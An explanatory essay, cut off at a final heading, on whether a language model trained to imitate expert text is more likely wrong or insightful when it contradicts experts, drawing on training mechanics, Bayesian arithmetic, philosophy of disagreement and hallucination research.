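# When a model trained to imitate expert text contradicts the experts: error or insight?

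## What does it mean for a model trained on expert text to contradict experts?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, such as web pages, books, scientific papers, encyclopedias and program code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this type. Much of what they can tell a user about medicine or physics comes from the writing of doctors and physicists, mixed with a good deal of writing by amateurs.

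A model trained on expert text can contradict experts explicitly, by stating that a textbook is wrong, or implicitly, by giving an answer that cannot be true if the experts are right. One natural reaction is to suspect an error in reproduction, since a system built to reproduce what people write has no obvious way of being more accurate than they are. The opposite reaction is to treat the contradiction as a possible insight, since experts do make mistakes and a program that has processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime might expose some of them. The choice between these reactions now matters in practice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model of that name, one of the strongest available, as "more willing to question inherited conclusions" and presents this as a selling point.

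How much suspicion a dissenting answer deserves depends on how the model learned, and on what exactly it contradicts.

### Learning to predict what people write

Imitation training teaches a model to reproduce what people write by training it to predict the next piece of human-written text. The first and largest round of this training is usually called pretraining. Software first cuts each text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. At every position, the model uses the tokens so far to score each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives an example with a made-up vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08.

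The training program then compares the model's prediction with the word the author wrote, which here was "all". It computes a penalty called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. For "all", at .44, the loss is about 0.82. Had the author written "that", at .08, it would have been about 2.53. If the model had put nearly all its probability on the author's word, the loss would have been close to zero. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average loss, adds the author's word to the preceding text regardless of what the model predicted, and repeats the process at the next position. Current models are trained this way on a very large amount of data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text alone at more than ten trillion tokens.

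Nobody has to label anything as right or wrong during training, because the next word in the text serves as the correct answer. This is why the method scales so well and why a model learns so much from it. Knowing some arithmetic, for example, helps a model predict how "The square root of 4 is" continues. But Jurafsky and Martin add that a model may also learn to associate professors with men from enough sentences like "The professor said that he". The loss treats this stereotype the same way as the arithmetic.

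Training a model to imitate text rewards it for matching how often each continuation appears, whether or not that continuation is true. Suppose a collection contains a hundred sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is", and that eighty continue with "Sydney" and twenty with "Canberra", which is correct. The lowest average loss any model can reach on these sentences is about 0.50, which it reaches by giving "Sydney" a probability of 80% and "Canberra" 20%. A model that gave "Canberra" 99% and "Sydney" 1% would have an average loss of about 3.69, more than seven times as high, and training would push it back towards "Sydney".

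Jurafsky and Martin explain that models produce falsehoods because training them to imitate text has no way of ensuring that what they generate is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write that the training text inevitably contains errors and half-truths, but that a model fitted to it would produce some errors, including fabricated answers, even if every sentence in it were correct.

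A model can do better than the Australian example suggests because it predicts from context. People who write atlases nearly always write "Canberra", so a model can lower its loss by responding to cues about who is writing. After a page in the style of an atlas, it will give "Canberra" almost all of the probability. Imitation training can therefore produce mostly accurate answers, provided that the context calls for an expert and that the experts are mostly accurate. Even then, the model is reproducing what experts write, so its answers are accurate only to the extent that theirs are.

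### Temperature

After the model computes a probability for each possible token, the software still has to pick one. The simplest rule is to always take the most probable token, but Jurafsky and Martin note that this produces generic and repetitive text, so developers usually let the software choose at random, with more probable tokens more likely to be chosen. Temperature controls how strongly the choice favours those tokens. The software divides all the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature below one widens the gaps between the scores, which makes the most probable token even more likely to be chosen, while a temperature above one narrows them. The effect in the textbook's four-word example is as follows.

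| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | .95 | .05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | .59 | .32 | .07 | .02 |
| 1 | .44 | .33 | .15 | .08 |
| 10 | .27 | .26 | .24 | .23 |

Sampling temperature affects how often a model contradicts its sources. At temperature 1, the model that learned "Sydney" at 80% and "Canberra" at 20% contradicts the majority of its sources one time in five. At 0.1, the odds of "Sydney" rise from four to one to about a million to one, so the model almost always repeats the majority. At 10, it gives the two answers almost equally often. What the model has learned is the same at all three settings, but someone who saw only its answers might take it for a conformist at 0.1 and a free thinker at 10. A single dissenting answer may just be an unlikely draw, so it is worth asking the same question several times before drawing conclusions from it.

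### What comes after imitation

A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than answering questions. In a chapter on the later training stages, from an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reproduce a request that researchers gave to an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable guess about what might come next in a document but useless as an answer, and developers have added several further stages to fix this.

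The first is fine-tuning on demonstrations. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and continue training the model on them. People write some of these pairs by hand; for the multilingual collection Aya, 3,000 volunteers wrote about 204,000 of them in 65 languages. Others are converted from older datasets or generated by other language models. The procedure is the one described above, including the next-token loss, so this stage is still imitation training, but on better text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind these methods, describes the result as a model that imitates the ideal responses people have written.

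Training on human ratings changes the target from imitating text to producing answers that people prefer. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose one. In the most common version, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then apply reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes highly scored outputs more frequent. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a rater needs only an opinion about the end result and may have little or no expertise in how to produce it. In one of their examples, about whether garlic helps with colds, the answer that it can help but may make you stink is preferred to the answer that it might be one of the best natural antibiotics, so it would probably help. The preferred answer is more measured, which may be why it won, but the procedure didn't require anyone to find out whether garlic works. Whether this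 training brings the model nearer to the truth depends on how much the raters know.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training signal comes from an automatic check of the answer. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a compiler, a program's tests and a mathematics engine as typical checks. Many of these checks still depend on human knowledge because they compare the model's answer with a reference answer, and *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) counts this reliance on human annotation as a limit of the method. But unlike in the earlier stages, an answer can score well even if no person wrote it or liked it.

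The whole sequence is visible in OLMo 2, a small model, because the research institute AI2 developed it and publishes its training recipe. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reruns the later part of that recipe and lists what each stage optimises. The last part of pretraining and the fine-tuning stage both use the next-token loss. The next stage uses a preference objective, and the two rounds after that use a reward equal to ten times the score from an automatic verifier.

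The large commercial models have been through the same stages, although their makers disclose less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data, and Google (2026) lists the same three in a July training summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes pretraining followed by post-training and fine-tuning, with paid crowd workers selecting preferred answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reinforcement learning teaches the company's reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The underlying training text is no longer purely human either. OpenAI lists synthetic data from its earlier models among the training material for Astra, along with data made with experienced professionals.

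A model trained only to imitate is therefore an extreme case. Every commercial model was close to one before its later training, and researchers build them for experiments, but hardly anyone consults one today. The suspicion about disagreement with experts applies fully to such a model. For a model like Astra, it applies in proportion to how much of a given answer still rests on imitation. That share probably differs a great deal between a proof, where the model could have been trained with a checker, and a question about history or diet, where it learned mostly from text and ratings.

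### What the model contradicts

"The model disagrees with the experts" can describe situations that have little in common.

The mildest kind of contradiction is disagreement with one expert's answer. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter contains an example. Their figure, like the table above, gives "all" a probability of .44 at temperature 1, but a sentence in the text gives .45. The underlying scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which yield .44. A model that did the calculation and replied ".44" would correctly contradict a sentence by two leading experts. Most disputes with a single expert are about judgement more than slips, as when a chatbot suggests a different diagnosis from the one a patient's doctor gave. Even then, the model may have the advantage of repeating what most other doctors write. A model can contradict one expert by imitating the rest of the profession, without any insight beyond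 its sources, so this kind of disagreement is the least suspicious on its face.

Contradicting a field's well-tested consensus is a different matter. Suppose a model is given an inventor's drawings and predicts that the motor will put out more energy than it takes in. For that to be correct, the conservation of energy would have to be false, and well over a century of measurements in physics, chemistry and engineering would have to be wrong. A mistake in the model's reasoning would explain the output far more simply, and so would its training text, since hopeful inventors have written plenty about such motors.

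Nearly all experts in a field may also share beliefs that nobody has established. Mathematics has many of these, called conjectures. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only barely faster than *n*, and for decades most specialists agreed. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture, with a proof that outside mathematicians checked. A refinement by the mathematician Will Sawin shows that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement of the points has at least *n* to the power 1.014 such pairs.

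An expert consensus is the answer that most qualified experts in a field accept, whether or not anyone has proved it, so both the conservation of energy and Erdős's conjecture qualified. But the support behind a consensus matters a great deal when judging dissent from it. A belief that rests on experience and the absence of a counterexample may have had few chances to fail, whereas one that rests on tests or proofs has had many. The first kind is therefore more likely to be false, even before considering the model's output. The way to settle the dispute also differs. Mathematicians who doubted the result could check the proof line by line and did not have to trust the model.

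The unit distance problem has both kinds of consensus, a conjecture and a theorem. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved in 1984 that the number of pairs can grow no faster than *n* to the power 4/3. The model's result, with an exponent of 1.014, is consistent with that theorem. If the model had reported arrangements with *n* to the power 1.4 pairs, it would also have contradicted the experts, but mathematicians would have known without reading the argument that it contained a mistake.

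## Why would its dissent more likely be error than insight?

When a model trained only to imitate expert text contradicts the experts, the usual reason to suspect an error is where the model got its information.

1. What the model has learned about a subject came from text, and the reliable part of that text came mostly from experts.
2. The model has no separate contact with the facts. It has not examined the patient, run the experiment or looked through the telescope.
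3. When an answer departs from what the experts wrote, and no separate contact with the facts caused the departure, it is more likely to be noise than discovery.

Conclusion: when such a model contradicts the experts, it is more likely to be wrong than to have seen something they missed.

Noise here means anything that changes an answer without regard to its truth, such as an unlikely draw during sampling, a half-learned fact or an amateur's mistake from the same training text. The premise about noise is appealing largely because every answer incompatible with the experts' is wrong when they are right, but only some are right when the experts are wrong. An arbitrary change to an expert's answer can therefore make it worse in many ways and better in only a few.

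That premise is the easiest one to dispute. Somebody locked in a library has no contact with the facts beyond the books, but could still notice that two of them contradict each other, or that nobody has drawn an obvious conclusion from a third. A model might do the same. Its dissent would still more likely be error than insight, but only if such insights are rarer than its errors.

### Dissenting rarely and dissenting wrongly

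People who argue that such a model's dissent is more likely error than insight often conflate the claim that a model trained to imitate experts will rarely contradict them with the claim that it will usually be wrong when it does. Neither claim implies the other. A model that rarely dissents could be right every time, and one that is always wrong when it dissents could still dissent often. Most of the well-known statements of the argument are about how rarely models dissent.

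Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes a thought experiment by the psychologist Adam Mastroianni, in which someone starts up a super-smart AI in ancient Greece, feeds it all human knowledge and asks it how to land on the moon. Mastroianni expects it to reply that this is impossible because the moon is a god. The AI in this story fails to dissent when it should, so the story gives no reason to distrust an AI that replied that the moon was a rock. Anaxagoras also taught in the fifth century BC that the moon was made of earth. All human knowledge would have included his view, so the AI might sometimes have correctly contradicted the majority just by repeating him.

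Thomas Wolf, of the AI company Hugging Face, makes a similar complaint in *The Einstein AI model* (2025). He was a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, but as a doctoral student he was shocked that he could hardly invent anything that wasn't already in a book and found it very hard to question what he had learned. He thinks AI developers are building "very obedient students" of the same type. In his view, these models lack the ability Copernicus showed when he proposed that the earth orbits the sun, which contradicted all the knowledge of his day, or in machine-learning terms, his whole training dataset. Wolf wants developers to find a way to give models an incentive to question their training data.

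Such an incentive would produce more dissent, but a model rewarded just for contradicting its sources could collect the reward while being wrong nearly every time. Many of Copernicus's contemporaries also had unorthodox ideas about the heavens, and few people remember them. Wolf was also writing before May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. He expected AI to find elegant proofs soon, and said these wouldn't count as the paradigm shifts he had in mind. But the disproof contradicted what most specialists believed, so it is closer to what he asked for than an elegant proof of something they already accepted.

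Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, explain why a model would lean towards consensus. Scientific publishing favours positive results over negative ones, and ideas that fit the prevailing theory over ideas that challenge it. A model trained on published papers learns the field's consensus as its prior (its expectation before it sees the evidence in a particular case), which biases it against suggestions too unlike that consensus. Training on human ratings strengthens this bias because the raters' preferences reflect the same consensus. Bisht and colleagues also asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences, and the models' answers converged on similar meanings.

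Bisht and colleagues use Dan Shechtman as their historical example. In 1982 he observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which an established theorem ruled out for periodic crystals. Other scientists were hostile for several years, and he received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 29 years after the discovery. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded his finding because it disagreed with the training text.

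That is plausible, but Shechtman's case also shows how much observation matters. He had a diffraction pattern. If a model had announced crystals with five-fold symmetry in 1981 from the published literature alone, it would have been right, but crystallographers would have had no good reason to believe it. The theorem still holds, because it covers only periodic crystals and the order in Shechtman's material never exactly repeats.

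The same paper describes a model that did have information the literature lacked. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine learning model on unpublished failed attempts at chemical synthesis. The trials it selected for making new vanadium selenite compounds did better than those chosen by experienced chemists. The argument gives no reason to suspect this model, because its information did not come from the experts' published text. Bisht and colleagues also make exceptions for mathematics, where software can check a proof within seconds, and for connecting the literature of separate fields.

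Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, comes closer to the claim that dissent is usually wrong. Likelihood is the probability that a model gives to a piece of text, and imitation training aims to maximise it. Lopez-Paz argues that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. It isn't necessary because improbable things happen, such as somebody winning the lottery. It isn't sufficient because a lie repeated a million times in the training text becomes highly probable but is still false.

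If a model assigns a dissenting claim a low probability, that may only mean that few people have written it down. But a high probability isn't a sign of discovery. Likelihood is still evidence of truth as long as experts mostly write true things, just as smoke is evidence of fire even though either can occur without the other.

One of Lopez-Paz's examples shows how a model's dissent can be confident but worthless. A program learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. It gets every training picture right by labelling green pictures as cows and beige ones as camels, and memorising the exceptions. On new photographs, it labels every cow on a beach as a camel. Everyone who sees those pictures will disagree with the program, and running it again won't help, because the error is systematic rather than random.

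Lopez-Paz would rather judge a statement by whether it holds up across relevant changes in the setting, much as physicists count a quantity as objective if all observers get the same value for it. That test would catch the cow program once the background changed. It would be less likely to catch an error that every source shares, because such an error would probably survive any rewording of the question.

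### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say how often dissent would be wrong. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that the consensus is wrong, given the dissent = odds before the dissent × likelihood ratio

The odds before the dissent come from the base rate, which here is how often a consensus of this kind is wrong. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the model dissents when the consensus is wrong than when it is right. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the likelihood that imitation training maximises.)

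Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions on which the experts have a consensus, and the consensus is wrong on 100 of them. If the model dissents 2% of the time whether the consensus is right or wrong, it will dissent on 2 of the 100 questions where the consensus is wrong and on 198 of the 9,900 where it is right. The consensus is therefore wrong in only 2 of the model's 200 dissents, or 1%, which is the same rate as among all 10,000 questions. The likelihood ratio is one, so the model's dissent is no evidence that the consensus is wrong.

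If the consensus is wrong on 100 of 10,000 questions, a model with some real ability might dissent on 20% of those 100 and on 2% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of ten. It would then dissent 218 times, and the consensus would be wrong in 20 of those cases. That is 9%, much higher than the 1% base rate, but the experts are still right in about ten out of eleven of these disputes.

Finally, if a checker passes 90% of the true dissents and 1% of the false ones, about 18 true dissents and about 2 false ones remain. A dissent that passes the check is therefore right about 90% of the time.

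| Model | Dissents where the consensus is wrong | Dissents where it is right | Share where the consensus is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dissents on 2% of questions whatever the truth | 2 | 198 | 1% |
| Dissents on 20% of the consensus's errors | 20 | 198 | 9% |
| Dissents on all of the consensus's errors | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| Dissents on 20% of the errors, then a checker | 18 | 2 | 90% |

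Suppose the expert consensus is wrong on 1% of questions, or 100 out of 10,000. A model's dissent is then more likely right than wrong only if the model is more than 99 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a correct one (a likelihood ratio above 99). A model that caught 20 of the 100 errors would have to object to fewer than 20 of the 9,900 correct answers. Even a model that caught all 100 errors would be wrong in about two thirds of its dissents if it also objected to 2% of the correct answers. These figures are invented, and finding the real ones requires audits of actual disputes.

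The checker does far more than the model to separate true dissents from false ones. It passes true dissents 90 times as often as false ones, while the model is only ten times as likely to dissent when the experts are wrong as when they are right. If the same checker screened the dissents of the model that objects at random, nearly half of those it passed would be right.

The base rate of expert error matters as much as the model's reliability. Suppose the 10,000 questions concern beliefs that experts share but have never properly tested, and that 2,000 of these beliefs are false. The model with a likelihood ratio of ten would now dissent correctly 400 times and incorrectly 160 times, making it right in 71% of its dissents. If a consensus instead had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the same model's dissent would raise that chance to only about one in 100,000. It would therefore be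 consistent to believe the model in the first case and dismiss it in the second.

This arithmetic also applies to people, such as a retired engineer who writes to physicists about a flaw in relativity. The premises about imitation matter because they are reasons to expect a likelihood ratio near one. But when the base rate is low, a model can have a ratio well above one and still be wrong most of the time it dissents.

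All of these percentages also concern whether the consensus is wrong, which doesn't establish that the model's alternative is right. The two are equivalent on a yes-or-no question, but most questions have more than two possible answers. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) describes a doctor as choosing among tens of thousands of medicines. If the standard drug for a condition turns out to be useless, the drug a model proposed instead may not work either. Suppose the model's own answer is right in half of the 20 cases where it correctly rejects the consensus. Then only 10 of its 218 dissents, under 5%, give the right answer. For the same reason, it matters whether a check refutes the consensus or confirms the model's alternative. A counterexample shows that a general claim is false, but showing that the alternative drug works requires a successful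 trial.

### Testimony against interest

One reply to Mastroianni and Wolf is that the model's conformity is a reason to take its dissents more seriously. A jury will give little weight to a mother's testimony that her son was at home on the night of a burglary, but it will give weight to her testimony that he was out, because she had every reason to say otherwise. By the same reasoning, if training pulls a model so hard towards the consensus, something strong must have overcome that pull on the rare occasions when it dissents.

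Goldman cites figures that help to test this, from a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies sponsored by drug companies. Goldman uses this as evidence that interests distort what experts conclude. But it also seems to follow that an unfavourable conclusion from a company-sponsored study should carry unusual weight.

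Whether an unfavourable conclusion is stronger evidence when it comes from a company-sponsored study depends on how those 5% are divided between good and bad drugs, which the percentages alone do not show. Suppose half of the drugs are bad. Company-sponsored studies might reach unfavourable conclusions on 9% of the bad drugs and 1% of the good ones, for an average of 5% and a likelihood ratio of 9. Nonprofit studies might do so on 66% of the bad drugs and 10% of the good ones, for an average of 38% and a ratio of 6.6. The reluctant source would then provide stronger evidence. But company-sponsored studies could instead reach unfavourable conclusions on 5% of both the bad drugs and the good ones, perhaps because some trials were badly run. Their unfavourable reports would be just as rare but would provide no evidence that a drug is bad.

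Likewise, if the model that dissents on 20% of the consensus's errors and 2% of its correct answers becomes ten times as reluctant to dissent, its correct dissents fall from 20 to 2 and its incorrect ones from about 200 to about 20. About 9% of its dissents are still correct. Reluctance makes dissent more credible only if it reduces false dissents by a larger proportion than true ones.

A mother who testifies against her son is credible because she knows where he was, and that knowledge overcomes her wish to protect him. An imitation-trained model has no separate contact with the facts, so something else must lead it to depart from the consensus. If its dissent is a random draw, there is no reason for it to happen more often where the experts are wrong. If its dissent is a trace of the experts' error in the training text, such as an awkward result or a dissenting minority, it will be more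 likely where they are wrong, perhaps two or three times as likely. But if the consensus is wrong 1% of the time, the model's dissent must be more than 99 times as likely where the experts are wrong as where they are right before it is more likely to be right than wrong. Nothing about imitation training suggests a ratio that high.

### Independence

Philosophers who study disagreement had worked out much of this before language models existed, with people in the role of the model. Goldman asks what a layperson should make of it when many experts agree. He starts with one expert's belief and calculates its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that she would hold the belief if it were true divided by the probability that she would hold it if it were false. When another expert agrees with her, the layperson multiplies this by a further ratio:

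probability that the other expert agrees with her if the belief is true ÷ probability that he agrees with her if it is false

A disciple who believes whatever his guru believes is certain to agree with him whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio of the two probabilities is one and his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who follows an expert only 80% or 40% of the time, if he is equally likely to follow her whether or not she is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

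If a model dissents from the experts 2% of the time whether they are right or wrong, neither its agreement nor its dissent is evidence for or against their view. Each is equally likely in both cases.

Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can be independent enough to count. The second person may have reached it by a separate route, such as his own experiment. Or he may have listened to the first expert's reasons, thought of objections she hadn't considered, and found answers to them. A model trained by imitation can't run experiments, but it may be able to critically examine the experts' reasons, at least when it can check the arguments from the text alone. For example, a model that recalculates a textbook figure and finds the last digit wrong has done more than reflect the author's opinion, even though it has looked at no new facts about the world.

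Goldman's principle that dependent opinions add nothing is controversial. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that it is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Zach Barnett defends a more precise version in *Belief Dependence*. He begins with a cheat in a logic exam who sees that Anna has one answer while Beth and Chad both have another. The cheat remembers seeing Chad copy from Beth, so the two-to-one majority no longer seems to favour their answer. Barnett discusses an objection from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, that Chad's agreement would count for something if he had checked Beth's answer, or at least considered whether she was reliable, before copying it. On Barnett's account, a second opinion adds nothing when someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty.

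When several models dissent together, one model's answer makes the others' fairly predictable if they learned from overlapping text. The convergence that Bisht and colleagues found among 12 models suggests that this is often the case. Three chatbots that reject a textbook may therefore provide little more evidence against it than one.

Barnett also has an example that favours dissenters. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, while millions of other people judge it by its strut. Both methods are 90% reliable and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn judges a chicken to be female and the millions judge it to be male, an onlooker has no reason to favour either side, because the millions all use the same method and their agreement with each other adds no evidence. An expert consensus can be like this too, if everyone in the field relies on the same method or the same famous paper.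 The case against a dissenting model therefore rests on where its method came from, not on how many experts it contradicts. Dawn has her own method with known reliability, whereas a model trained on the writings of the millions has learned their method, perhaps imperfectly.

### Track record

Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) gives a general rule for disagreements, which an expert can apply when a model contradicts her. Her confidence that she is right should equal the probability she would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in a dispute of this kind. In the worked example, she should therefore start from a 9% probability that the model is right, however strong her own reasoning now seems.

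How likely a dissenter is to be right depends partly on how absurd the dissenting answer seems. In an example Elga borrows from David Christensen, two friends work out the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. Even if they are equally good at arithmetic, the friend with $28 can reasonably think he is right, because he knew beforehand that an answer he finds absurd is much more likely to be the mistaken one. Similarly, Elga trusts his weather forecaster about snow, but would conclude that she was crazy if she predicted a rain of eggplants. A model's endorsement of a perpetual motion machine should likewise be treated as an error, even if the model has an excellent record on ordinary physics.

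Elga also argues that disagreements alone can't show who is the better judge. Two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about who won. If one of them is 70% confident in his own verdict each time they disagree, he will end up extremely confident that he is the better judge, without ever having found out which horse won. Elga calls this absurd. Experts who grade a model against their own answer key run the same risk, because they count every departure from their view as the model's mistake. A low score can't show that the model's dissents are wrong unless there is independent reason to trust the key. The argument from imitation avoids this problem because it starts from how the model learned, not from a tally of disagreements.

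Recent work on AI as an epistemic authority, meaning a source people have good reason to defer to, reaches a similar view. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) bases legitimate authority on a sufficient understanding of what a technology does and cannot do, as with a calculator.

When a model trained to imitate experts contradicts them, knowing how it gets its answers is a reason to side with the experts. By contrast, when a calculator contradicts an accountant, most people rightly side with the calculator because they know how it gets its answers.

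In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Benjamin Lange (2025) argues that people should defer to a proven AI system by default, but should not simply replace their own judgement with the system's, even if it reliably outperforms them. Replacement has the advantage that mixing in a less reliable party's judgement can only lower accuracy, but Lange rejects it, partly because such systems are opaque and give few signs when they fail. He would have users withhold deference in certain circumstances, including when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, or when a comparably reliable authority disagrees. A dispute between a model and the experts meets the second condition almost by definition, so a good general record isn't enough to settle it in the model's favour.

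A record of past disputes would be more useful. Goldman thinks that track records may be a layperson's best evidence about experts, and he explains how laypeople can check them. Few people today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will know. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, laypeople can infer that she knows something they don't. A model's dissents can build up a track record in the same way, as long as somebody writes them down before the answer is known.

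The record has to cover the model's dissents specifically, because its overall accuracy is almost no guide to how often they are correct. If the 10,000 questions in the worked example are all yes-or-no questions, the model that dissents at random gets 97.0% of them right, and the model that catches a fifth of the consensus's errors gets 97.2%. The second model's dissents are nine times as likely to be correct, but the two models would look the same on an ordinary test.

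## What makes an imitation-trained model dissent?

A track record of a model's dissents takes a long time to build, and most users will never have one. The next best evidence is why the model disagreed with the experts. Dissent is informative when its cause is more common where the experts are wrong, but some causes produce only noise.

### Fabrication

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

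Their explanation starts from the observation that producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Suppose there are a million plausible false statements. Mix true statements from the training text with an equal number of false ones picked at random, and count the model as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above one in a million. The model can then misjudge a statement in two ways. If it accepts a false one, it will also sometimes write it, because it has given it a noticeable probability. If it rejects true ones, the probability they should have had goes to other statements that the model considers unlikely, and nearly all of those are false. Adding the two together gives the result:

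error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

Birthdays show how tight this bound can be. A model that has no information about someone's birthday, but always names a date, should give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the model classifies every date as false, including the true one. True dates make up half the mixture, so the misclassification rate is 50%. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 99.7%, and the actual rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

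The proof assumes error-free training text, so these errors come from facts that follow no pattern and appear too rarely in the text. To estimate how many such facts there are, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom make mistakes about Einstein's birthday, which appears many times.

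A model could avoid all of this by answering "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of answers with a calculator attached would never fabricate anything if it returned "I don't know" for every other question. But most tests discourage such answers. Suppose a model can reliably answer 70 questions out of 100 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It will score 73 on average if it guesses and 70 if it answers "I don't know" instead. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is, for example, more than 90% confident, and deducting nine points for a mistake. A guess with a 10% chance of success would then lose eight points on average.

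A fabricated answer that contradicts the experts is almost no evidence that they are wrong, because fabrication depends on how often a fact appears in the text, not on whether the experts have it right. Experts are probably also less reliable on matters that only one document mentions, so fabricated answers may contradict a mistaken record slightly more often than a correct one. But even when the record is mistaken, the fabricated answer is unlikely to be right. If an obituary gives the wrong birthday and a model makes up a different one, the model's date has about a 1 in 364 chance of being correct.

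Asking the same question again often exposes a fabrication, as it did with the three birthdays, but it doesn't expose every error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters, so it makes the same kind of mistake every time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

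### Myths and crank theories

Training text also contains many statements that experts reject. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for humans. *DISCO* (2025), which uses the test, gives the example of a question about which company makes the objectively best razor a man can get. Models often answer "Gillette", probably because the training text contains the company's advertising, but according to the answer key, no answer is objectively correct.

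The largest models that Lin and colleagues tested were generally the least truthful. They were better at predicting what people write, including myths, so better imitation led to more dissent from the experts. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, an update from January 2025, reports that larger models no longer do worse, even with pretraining alone. It also reports that chat models do substantially better than equally capable models that have only been pretrained, which suggests that much of the suppression of myths comes from later training. High scores on the original multiple-choice version deserve some scepticism, though, because *Gaming TruthfulQA* shows that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on it without seeing the questions. The update introduced a two-choice format to fix this.

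Chatbots still repeated many dubious claims when asked leading questions. In February 2025, researchers asked each of five popular chatbots 50 health questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 49.6% of the answers were problematic and 19.6% highly so. According to BMJ (2026), whose journal published the audit, the researchers designed the questions to push the models towards misinformation, so these rates are probably well above what ordinary questions would produce. The chatbots are also nearly two years old now.

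A prompt's wording can make a model dissent, because the imitation that leads it to answer "Canberra" after a page written like an atlas also makes it more likely to give a crank's answer after a page written like a crank's. If a model rejects homeopathy when a pharmacist asks but recommends it when the question uses the vocabulary of an alternative-health forum, the recommendation is only evidence of how people on such forums write.

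Popular belief sometimes contains information that experts lack. In the eighteenth century many scholars dismissed country people's reports of stones falling from the sky, but the country people had seen the stones fall and were right. A model that repeated their reports would have dissented informatively, because the witnesses had observed what the model could not. Patients' accounts of a drug's side effects may be similarly informative. But the makers of perpetual motion machines have no observations that physicists lack, and they post their theories on forums whether or not anything is wrong with physics. So dissent that a model copies from amateurs is worth about as much as the amateurs' own evidence, which on most scientific questions is very little.

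### Outdated text

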